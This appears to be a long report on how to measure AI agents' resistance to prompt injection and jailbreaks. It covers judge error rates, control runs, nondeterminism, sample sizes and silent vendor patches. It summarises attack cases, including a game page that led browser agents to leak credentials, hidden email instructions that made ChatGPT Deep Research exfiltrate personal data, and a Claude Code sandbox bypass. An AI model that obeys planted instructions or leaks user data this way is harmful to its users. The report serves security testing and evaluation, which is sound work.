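Judges treat models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreaking study in which a rule-based judge put the success rate at 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the attacks, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent, which reversed the order. The same study found that its judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models.

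False positives matter most when real breaks are rare, as they now are for the strongest agents. If a product truly breaks in 1 per cent of runs, a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 will report breaks in about 5.9 per cent, and more than four-fifths of those reports will be false. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) used a language model to search GitHub for hidden attacks and had a similar problem. The model labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but human reviewers confirmed only 32. The reviewers also found 11 attacks that the model had labelled as something else.

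If the tester knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, which is the correct value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with the error rates estimated from human-labelled examples.

Those examples need to come from each product. Using A's error rates to correct B's score would give (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or about 0.73, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.60. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case from a comparison of two models' answers to biology questions. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error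 rates widened that deficit to 33.0 points. A different method that used labelled answers from each model got the order right but exaggerated Gemma's lead to about 15 points, so a good judge is still necessary even with correction.

A score of zero needs checking as well, because a judge that never recognises a break will report zero whatever the true rate is. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges in commercial agents, concludes that without independent human labels, a judge's 0 per cent sets no limit on the true rate. People therefore need to review a sample of the runs the judge recorded as held, along with those it recorded as broken.

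### The same task without the payload

Every test needs a control in which the product does the same task with the payload removed. This shows whether the product works under the test conditions. In Shaw's study, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten simple tool-use tasks. Few attacks could succeed against an agent that can't act, so Shaw reports the model's security as unmeasurable.

The control can also expose mistakes in the tester's set-up. An earlier report had concluded that another model, Gemma 4 12B, could not use tools, but the model passed all ten of Shaw's simple tasks. It had failed the earlier tasks because they referred to files and records that did not exist in the test environment.

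A control also shows how often the agent does harm without any attack. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) points out that, even without planted text, an agent can pay the wrong person or write to an app it was not supposed to use. In the benchmark data in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, agents took an unsafe action in 448 of the 1,207 attack runs where the search found no planted text. The search may have missed planted text in some of these runs, or the agents may have acted unsafely on their own. Clean runs of the same tasks would help separate these explanations.

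The clean version should differ from the attacked one only in the payload. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* tested 43 real attacks from GitHub issues and pull requests this way, giving each item to five models twice, once as posted and once without the hidden comments. Simulated tools recorded the models' requests without carrying them out. An action counted as obedience only if the hidden text had caused it.

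Without the control results, a weak product can look safe. Suppose product A completes the task in 95 of 100 clean runs and is compromised in 10 of 100 attacked runs, while the figures for product B are 40 and 5. B is compromised half as often, but perhaps only because it often fails before it can do any damage. Refusals also need to be compared with the clean runs, because if a product refuses the clean version of a task, its refusal of the attacked version is no evidence that it noticed the payload.

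## How many runs are needed when behaviour varies

An agent may obey a payload on one run and ignore the same payload on the next. Agents are inconsistent in ordinary work too. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. If a tester runs each product only once, some of the differences between products will be due to chance.

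In the twelve-assistant test, one of the nine assistants that fetched the page obeyed it. Imagine nine identical products that each break one time in nine. If each gets a single run, the chance that exactly one breaks is

9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸ ≈ 0.39

So about 39 per cent of such tests would show one failure among nine, which is the most likely result. A different product might fail next time. Mistral may be weaker than the other assistants, but this test can't show it.

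### Why results change from run to run

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the standard formula:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. In their example, four tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The software picks the highest-scoring token 87 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 64 per cent at 1 and 45 per cent at 2.

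In a chat, a different token may change only the wording of an answer. An agent's output also includes tool calls, so a different token can make the agent open another file or run another command. The model then reads the result of that call, so two runs that began identically can diverge further with every step.

The agent's surroundings also change. A search may return different pages, or a service may fail to respond. Some products send requests to more than one model, as Anthropic's did when its classifiers passed some of Fable 5.1's requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Memory is a particular problem, because an agent that remembers the first attack may treat the second differently. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) ran every injection 50 times and avoided this problem by giving each of its 1,200 runs a new container, an isolated copy of the software environment.

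A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes asking a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

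The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. Other customers' traffic can therefore slightly change a model's scores, which is enough to change which token comes first when two are almost tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the processors also matter. Models that reason at length before answering are especially sensitive, because a small early difference can change the rest of the reasoning.

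Engineers can remove this effect by making the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that software for running models has begun to adopt the method. But in a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output cut the whole server's speed by 56 per cent. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why companies mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification, not in live services.

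Setting the temperature to zero is no substitute for repeated runs when testing commercial agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 agent runs and found that scores varied between identical evaluations. The variation never fell at temperature zero and sometimes rose. According to the paper, a gain of three percentage points in a single evaluation could be due to chance.

Even if a product always responded the same way to the same input, changing a word in the payload or the emails in the user's inbox could change the outcome. A tester who knew the result for one input would therefore still know little about similar ones.

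Some systems vary very little between runs. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) attacked a system that chooses between listed options and repeated the whole test three times, with five calls per case. In 506 of 510 cases, the system chose the attacker's option equally often each time. On the *SaaS-Bench* task, a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs. Testers can't know in advance how much a product will vary, so they have to repeat runs to find out.

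### What a few runs can show

If a product breaks with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it holds n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all held | Highest plausible break rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
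| 300 | 1% |

A product that resists a payload once could still fail in most future runs. Resisting it ten times in a row is good evidence that the payload doesn't work half the time. But if runs are independent, a payload that works one time in five would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

Published intervals may differ slightly from this table. For an attack that failed in all 144 cases, *Learning to Inject* (2026) gives an upper limit of 2.6 per cent, while the formula above gives 2.1 per cent. The paper used the Wilson method, which also works when some attacks succeed, and its interval allows for error in both directions. For another attack on the same model, which succeeded in 3.4 per cent of cases, the interval runs from 1.5 to 7.9 per cent.

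These bounds apply only to runs like those tested. Willison (2026) discusses an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts to hijack it. If those attempts were independent samples of one kind of attack, the upper bound on its success rate would be about 0.05 per cent. Willison still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

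A single break often says more than a single hold. Take a robust product that breaks in 5 per cent of runs and a weak one that breaks in 50 per cent, and imagine that a tester has one of them but doesn't know which. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other, shows how far one run should change the tester's mind:

- After a break, the odds that the product is the weak one rise by a factor of 0.50 / 0.05 = 10.
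- After a hold, the odds that it is the robust one rise by a factor of 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9.

If the tester starts from even odds, one break makes them 91 per cent confident that the product is weak, but one hold makes them only 66 per cent confident that it is robust. It takes four holds to outweigh one break, so a row of single holds in a table is much weaker evidence than it looks beside a single break.

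This asymmetry depends on the exploit. If an attack breaks robust products half the time and weak ones 95 per cent of the time, the numbers swap and a hold becomes the stronger evidence. The best agents now resist most payloads, so testers will more often meet the first situation, where a break is the stronger evidence. Judge errors also weaken the evidence from a break. If the judge catches every real break but also reports a break in 5 per cent of the runs that held, the factor of 10 drops to 5.4.

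### Comparing two products

Imagine that product A holds in all ten of its runs and product B breaks in four of ten. There were four breaks in 20 runs. If the products were equally vulnerable, any four of the 20 runs would be equally likely to be the ones that broke. The chance that all four belong to the same product is

2 × 210 / 4,845 ≈ 0.09

where 4,845 is the number of ways to choose four runs from 20, and 210 is the number of ways to choose them from one product's ten. This is Fisher's exact test, and the result is its p-value: the chance of a gap at least this large between identical products. Many researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant, so a gap of 0 per cent against 40 per cent falls short. With five breaks for B, the p-value is 0.03. A single run can decide whether a result of this size counts as significant, which is a good reason to publish the counts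 and not only the verdict.

A tester who wants to find a real difference has to plan for enough runs. The table gives approximate numbers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the 0.05 level:

| True break rates | Runs needed on each product |
|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 20 |
| 10% and 30% | 62 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 1% and 3% | 770 |

With only ten runs on each product, Fisher's test would detect a difference between rates of 10 and 30 per cent about 6 per cent of the time. A tester who reports "no significant difference" from so few runs has learned almost nothing, because the test would probably give that result even if the rates differed by that much.

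A tester who runs both products on the same tasks can compare the results task by task. McNemar's test, which *Learning to Inject* applies, uses only the tasks on which the products had different outcomes and checks whether the attack succeeded against one product more often than chance would explain. Some tasks are easier to attack than others, and pairing the results keeps this variation from obscuring the difference between the products.

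*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) shows how paired results can vary between runs of the same agent. Its agents tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. With identical settings, the same agent reproduced 56 flaws in one run and 52 in the next. Eleven were reproduced only in the first run and seven only in the second. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.5 for that split, which is consistent with chance. If the two runs had been labelled with different vendors' names, a reader might have mistaken the four-point gap for a real difference.

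Comparing more products also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Twelve products make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. If all twelve were identical and the tester checked every pair at the 0.05 level, about three pairs could be expected to look different by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05 / 66, or about 0.0008. With ten runs per product, 0 breaks against 7 would not meet this threshold, and the tester would need 0 against 8.

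Holm's correction is a little less strict. It applies the full penalty to the smallest p-value and a slightly smaller one to each that follows. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) applied it to 37 comparisons between models. In one, the first model succeeded at a task in 61 of 100 runs and the second in 79 of 100. The p-value was 0.009 before the correction and 0.052 after it, so Erdem did not count the difference as significant.

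Testers can also make fewer comparisons. Comparing every pair of twelve agents takes 66 comparisons, but someone who only wants to know whether any of eleven rivals is safer than the agent their company already uses needs 11. They have to choose those 11 before seeing the results, because picking the largest gap in the table afterwards amounts to making all 66.

### Four hundred runs and an overloaded server

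Besides providing useful statistics, Erdem's study shows how repeated runs can go wrong. The four models in it were attackers, not targets. Each tried 100 times to break into a server with three deliberately vulnerable services, using the same instructions and software.

The models' behaviour varied widely from run to run. GPT-4o-mini took 98 different sequences of steps in its 100 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen coding model in 25. With 100 runs, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so Gemini's lead over Claude looks too large to be chance.

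However, 39 of Claude's runs ended early because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. Erdem's software did not retry after this error and recorded it as a refusal. An early draft of the paper reported that Claude refused 42 per cent of the time. Erdem then checked the logs and found that all 91 supposed refusals were the same error message, and that none of the four models had kept refusing once the software repeated that the test was authorised.

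The error also affects the ranking. Forty-two of Claude's runs hit at least one overload error, and three of those still succeeded. In the other 58, Claude broke into all three services every time. Claude therefore ranks second if every run counts and first if runs with overload errors are excluded. Neither ranking establishes which model is the more reliable attacker, because Claude ran at a temperature of 1.0 while the others ran at 0.3. Erdem had meant to use 0.3 for all four models but had not set it for Claude. Even equal settings might not have made the models comparable, since each company defines and applies temperature differently.

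In a prompt injection test, an agent whose server fails halfway through a task can't carry out the planted instruction, and a poorly written script might record that the agent resisted it. Testers should log service errors separately and repeat the affected runs. They should apply the same retry rule to every product, or a vendor with unreliable servers will appear to have well-defended agents.

The errors were spread unevenly over the seven hours of Claude's runs. One of the three attacks, on a web application's database, succeeded in 84 per cent of the first 50 runs and 54 per cent of the second 50. The other models showed no such trend. Stopping after 50 runs would have given a much higher success rate, with an interval that did not reflect the later decline. The formulas for intervals assume that every run has the same chance of success, which is not true when conditions change during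 the test.

Erdem tested the models one after another, so the overload affected only Claude. Mixing the products' runs in random order would spread some disturbances more evenly. It wouldn't correct for a failure at one vendor, but it would make the failure easier to see, because that vendor's results would worsen while the others' stayed the same.

Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target, and closer to 100 to detect medium-sized differences. Thirty runs are enough to distinguish a 75 per cent success rate from a 35 per cent one, but the table of sample sizes shows that they are far too few to compare the low rates at which exploits now succeed against leading agents.

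### When the attacker can try again

An attacker who fails once can often send the same text again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

An attack that works 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of working at least once in ten attempts, and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. The chance of at least one success is the right measure when an attacker can easily make many attempts and needs only one to work. For example, an attacker might put the same planted text in fifty repositories, hoping to steal a single credential. For a user whose agent reads one malicious page, the single-attempt rate is more relevant. The calculation also assumes that nobody intervenes. If an agent warns its user after the second attempt, the attacker may not be able to make all ten.

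Every product has to get the same number of attempts. Suppose two products each break in 10 per cent of attempts, and a tester tries the first once and the second up to ten times, stopping if it breaks. The first has a 10 per cent chance of being recorded as broken, and the second has a 65 per cent chance. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because a researcher who expects a product to be weak has a reason to keep trying.

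*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reduced this kind of imbalance between two attack methods by limiting each to five candidate responses per goal. This also required cutting the number of separate searches one method made, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the limit.

Companies don't all publish the same measure. A comparison by VentureBeat of safety documents from spring 2026 found that Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.8 gave rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, while OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gave a single score. The formula looks like a way to convert one into the other, but it can be badly wrong:

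| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The measured rates for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and those for Sol from Schneier on Security. The formula's predictions are too high in each case because it assumes that every scenario has the average rate.

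Suppose ten scenarios have an average success rate of 3 per cent. If the rate is 3 per cent in all ten, fifteen attempts at each will break about 37 per cent of them. If the rate is 30 per cent in one and zero in the rest, fifteen attempts at each will almost certainly break that one and none of the others, for a total of 10 per cent. CAISI's repeated attempts broke fewer scenarios than the formula predicts because success rates also varied between its scenarios.

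The kernel agents in *Patch-to-PoC* behaved similarly. Two runs solved 56 and 52 of the 100 cases, and 63 between them. If success had been equally likely in every case, the combined total should have been about 79. A third attempt at the remaining cases solved one more, and further attempts solved none.

Chouldechova and colleagues showed that the spread of success rates across requests can change while the average stays about the same. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models, taking 49 responses to each request at each of 49 settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20 per cent at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but they also gave some requests that had almost never worked a small chance of success on each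 attempt, which added up over 49 attempts.

Two agents with the same single-attempt rate can therefore differ greatly against a persistent attacker. To measure this difference, a tester should make all K attempts in every scenario and count the scenarios where at least one succeeds. Publishing the rate for each scenario also helps readers see whether a low average comes from rare failures in every scenario or consistent failure in one.

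### Many runs of the same attack

A tester who wants to measure a method of attack, and not just one payload, needs several variants. Runs of the same variant tend to succeed or fail together, however, so they are not independent evidence about the method. Statisticians account for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs of each variant, and ρ (rho) measures how alike those runs are. It is 0 when runs of the same variant are no more alike than runs of different variants, and 1 when each variant either always works or never does. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

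Take 20 variants with ten runs each and a ρ of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 200 runs are worth about 36. If the measured break rate is 20 per cent, the margin of error grows from about 5.5 percentage points either way to 13. The same 200 runs would be worth more if the tester spread them over more variants:

| Variants | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
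|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 36 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 67 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 133 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 40 |

In the last row, ten times as many runs of the same 20 variants add only as much information as about three more independent runs. Some repeats are still needed to estimate ρ and to distinguish attacks that work every time from those that work occasionally, which are less dangerous to a particular victim. The design effect doesn't apply to a test of a single payload.

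Testers can also allow for the similarity without estimating ρ. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) tested five models on 100 customer-service attack scripts, and two model judges scored each reply. This produced 1,000 scores from only 100 scripts. To calculate the uncertainty, Zhang repeatedly drew scripts at random, allowing repeats and keeping each script's scores together. The spread of the resulting rates reflects the number of scripts rather than the number of scores.

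This assumes that the variants really differ. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that learn from their successes. Against a small model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of 560 tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection to resist attacks, and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on.

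The larger collection gave the weaker defence. In the worst of the three tests, attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5 per cent of tasks and the other copy in 27.5 per cent. The researchers think the tools had found a few tricks that worked, such as telling the agent that its user's task was already finished, and kept rewording them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) likewise says the larger collection added copies without adding coverage. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

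The training result is less certain than it sounds. The test had only 40 tasks, and the gap was 19 hijacked tasks against 11, for which Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.1. Zorz also notes that the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The same pattern appeared in three of the four combinations of model and training method and reversed in the fourth, but apart from the 19-to-11 result, the gaps were only one or two tasks.

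The researchers also have more direct evidence that the attacks were repetitive. A language model described how each successful attack had diverted the agent, and the researchers reduced these descriptions to a set of recurring strategies. Another model then rated how fully those strategies explained a separate group of attacks, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. As RL-Hammer's collection grew, its score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on a Llama model. PISmith's score stopped improving after the first two of nine stages. The researchers' own tool, which is rewarded for finding new strategies, reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same two models. The scores depend on a model's judgement and on one group of comparison attacks, and the researchers' tool was trained on a version of the same measure, which may have inflated its scores. But the results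 suggest that thousands of successful attacks can use few distinct strategies.

In a cross-vendor test, the number of variants can be as misleading as the number of runs. If the 20 variants in the earlier example use only four strategies, the tester should treat each strategy as a group of 50 runs. Even if runs within a strategy are only loosely alike, with a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 15.7, so the 200 runs give about as much information as 13 independent runs. Rewording the four strategies another hundred times would barely raise that number, but adding a fifth strategy with 50 runs would raise it to about 16.

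## Versions that change and fixes that are not announced

Ten runs of a payload give a rate for a product only if it doesn't change between runs. Vendors update their agents often, and many updates happen on their servers without the user installing anything. If a table of results omits the dates, a reader can't tell which entries still hold.

### BioShocking

In late June 2026, LayerX published an attack that had worked on six browser agents. The company named it BioShocking, after a video game whose main character believes in a false reality. LayerX built a web page with a game that rewarded wrong answers and asked each agent to play. Once an agent accepted that normal rules did not apply, it copied login credentials from an account the user was signed in to, as if this were part of the game. The credentials came from a harmless test file. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers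 Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, none of the agents flagged the theft as a violation of its rules.

LayerX listed when it had reported the attack to each vendor and what came of the report:

| Product | Vendor | Report sent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Perplexity | 20 October 2025 | Closed / ignored |
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
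| Genspark Browser | Genspark | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | Sigmabrowser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude extension for Chrome | Anthropic | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

One idea worked on products from six companies, which suggests that the products share a weakness. LayerX presumably broke each product before writing to its vendor, so the dates of those messages show roughly when the attack worked. For Comet, that was at least eight months before publication.

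The results can't show which product is safest. LayerX gives no run counts, version numbers or test dates.

The status column mostly records vendors' correspondence with LayerX, although it looks like a safety ranking with Atlas at the top. "No response" means that a vendor did not reply, but it may still have changed its product. "Patch failed" means that at least one attempted fix did not stop the attack, but the entry has no date, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic has shipped another fix since. LayerX must have re-tested Anthropic's product to know that the patch failed, but it doesn't mention re-testing the products of vendors that never answered, so a vendor that tries to fix a flaw can end up with a worse-looking entry than one that does nothing.

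Even "Fixed" is hard to interpret. OpenAI shipped a security update for Atlas that included a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) dates the announcement to the week of 23 December, about eight weeks after LayerX's report, and says OpenAI was responding to attacks it had found in its own testing. That update may have stopped BioShocking as a side effect, or OpenAI may have made a separate fix for the game. The general update would probably protect users against more attacks than a fix for the game alone.

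News outlets soon reported the statuses. Android Authority wrote that the vendors' responses "haven't been as reassuring as you might hope". Someone choosing a browser that week could easily have assumed the table described the products then available, although some of the test results were probably more than six months old.

LayerX also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells software that protects companies' browsers, including AI browsers, and benefits if customers think the agents are unsafe on their own. That interest is a reason to want the missing counts and dates, though not to doubt that the attack worked, especially if two vendors tried to fix it.

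### What can change under one name

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, define a silent update as a change that materially affects how a system behaves for users but that the provider doesn't publicly disclose. Almost any part of a product can change under the same name, with or without an announcement:

- The model can change. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months.
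- The vendor can rewrite the system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, as Google did after Guan's report.
- Filters can differ. Microsoft's Azure service screens content by default when it serves OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own programming interface (API) does not apply that filter.
- The agent can gain or lose tools and permissions. Google let Gemini type into web pages partway through Roesner and Kohlbrenner's browser study.
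- Default settings can change, and the user's account tier may decide who can change them back. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code users could raise it again, but people on the Pro versions of Claude's desktop app and of Cowork, another Anthropic agent, could not.

Vendors can also release a change to some users before others. In spring 2026, customers complained for weeks that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes, which also affected Cowork and the company's kit for building agents, and said that the API was unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change reached a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described very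 different symptoms. Two people testing Claude Code on the same day might have been testing different versions, and someone testing the model through the API would have missed all three changes.

Testers often can't find out which version of a model they are testing. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version of the model the chatbot uses. Only two of the nine publish a central list that matches general model names to dated versions. Even when an API returns a dated name, testers have to trust the provider, because Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check that the model, system prompt and filters are the ones the provider evaluated.

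### Evidence of drift

Researchers have measured version drift, the change in a product's behaviour over time, since soon after ChatGPT appeared. Chen, Zaharia and Zou queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 for *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023). According to Facchini's summary in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), each model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code very differently in June than in March. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models.

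In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a statistical test for a related question, which model an API is really serving. The tester collects answers from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same source. Because it needs a trusted copy, the test suits open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) builds on the idea. It points out that companies hosting these models can save money by quietly serving a smaller or compressed version. A dishonest host might also recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the real model, so the paper aims for a method that resists this. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) offers a low-cost test for relays, which are services that pass customers' requests on to a model.

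A closed model has to be monitored differently, because the tester can compare it only with its own past behaviour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token of output and record the log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each possible token. These vary a little from call to call, so the researchers average them and test whether the averages have changed. The method can detect a single step of additional training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But it only works where the API returns the probabilities, and it can't detect a change in the software around the model. It also picks up changes far too small to affect an attack. A tester can therefore use it to decide when to re-run an exploit, but still has to re-run it to find out whether the outcome has changed.

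Facchini's own experiment shows that a version date in a model's name does not guarantee stable behaviour. In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini had OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 decide how much to invest in an imaginary start-up. Each round had 5,400 calls covering 216 versions of the founder's profile, and the saved prompts from the two rounds were byte-for-byte identical. Both times the model offered more money to founders from elite universities, but the premium in the second round was about four fifths as large as in the first.

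The cause is uncertain. OpenAI may have changed the model's default settings, filters or hardware. Facchini's software did not save the model name that the server returned in 2025, so the first round's version is inferred from the name the software requested. The study measured bias, which may drift more or less than resistance to attacks. Some behaviour is more stable. Facchini cites a 2025 study that compared an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 on 18 biases in managerial decisions and found their responses largely consistent.

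The other three models from Facchini's first round were harder to revisit. Providers had retired two of them, and the third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. A tester who plans to repeat an exploit in a year may find the product no longer exists.

### A silent patch in ChatGPT

A silent patch is a fix that a vendor deploys without announcing it publicly. The security company Radware recorded one in its timeline for an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can search the web and a user's email to write a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how hidden instructions in an email made the agent send personal details from the inbox to an outside server. After several designs failed, the researchers found one that they say worked every time in repeated tests, but they don't give the number of tests.

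Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. According to its timeline, OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in early August without telling Radware. OpenAI acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware doesn't explain how it dated the fix, but presumably its researchers noticed that the attack had stopped working.

Suppose another tester had obtained the payload in mid-August and tried it on ChatGPT and several rival agents. ChatGPT would probably have resisted it, because OpenAI would have had the attack for about two months and already fixed the flaw. The rival vendors might never have heard of it. If some of their agents had failed, the tester might have wrongly reported that OpenAI's agent was naturally more resistant.

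Vendors and researchers sometimes disagree about whether a patch was silent. SecurityWeek reported Guan's complaint that Anthropic had silently fixed a way around Claude Code's network restrictions. Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed the problem before he reported it. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, the change appeared in a public code repository on 27 March 2026 and in version 2.1.88 of the product four days later, but reportedly not in the release notes. A tester who had recorded the version number could still tell whether a result came from before or after the fix, but a record of only "Claude Code, March 2026" would not be specific enough.

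### Who knew about the attack, and when

Researchers usually tell vendors about a flaw privately before publishing it. This protects users, but it makes a later comparison less fair. While the report is private, only the vendors who have received it can respond, so a re-test during this period partly measures which vendors were told first.

Publication changes the comparison again, because every vendor can now read the report. Some will block the published payload within days, and developers can add it to the training data for their next models. A re-test several months later then shows how each vendor responded to the report. Buyers may reasonably want to know that, but the re-test doesn't show how the products would have handled an attack that nobody had seen.

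In the BioShocking case, Perplexity had about eight months' notice before publication and Anthropic about five. Anyone who re-ran the game in July 2026 would have been comparing vendors with different amounts of time to prepare.

Publicity can lead a vendor to change its product quietly even when it disputes the findings. In November 2025 the security company SquareX reported that a hidden part of Perplexity's Comet could run commands on a user's computer. TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"* carried the company's denial. According to the newsletter *Open Sesame!*, Perplexity silently disabled the capability after publication. If so, a tester who checked SquareX's finding afterwards would have failed to reproduce it and might have concluded that it had always been false.

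To avoid these problems, the tester can finish the first round on every product before telling any vendor, then send all the reports on the same day. LayerX sent its first and last reports 98 days apart. The first round should be short, because users remain exposed while it lasts. If some vendors already know about the attack, the tester should list when each one learned of it, and can also add variants that no vendor has seen.

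### Distinguishing a change from chance

A product that broke last month and holds today may have changed, or the result may be luck. Suppose a payload breaks a product in 8 of 10 runs in March and 1 of 10 in June. Fisher's exact test can compare two dates in the same way as two products. Of the 167,960 ways to place the 9 breaks among the 20 runs, 460 put at least 8 in March, so the p-value is

2 × 460 / 167,960 ≈ 0.0055

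Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 180 such comparisons, so the product's behaviour has very probably changed.

If the tester had run the payload only once each month, and it broke the product in March but not in June, the p-value would be 1, because the single break was equally likely to come in either month if nothing had changed. The result would be no evidence of a change. Three breaks in March and three holds in June would give a p-value of 0.1, and four of each would give 0.03. To detect a patch with this test, a tester therefore needs at least four runs before it and four after, and more if the product doesn't break every time.

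Published claims about silent changes sometimes rest on very little repetition. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that Anthropic may have silently changed its infrastructure. That is possible, but a model that writes slightly different code each time could produce the same result without any such change. The paper describes these tests as limited in scale.

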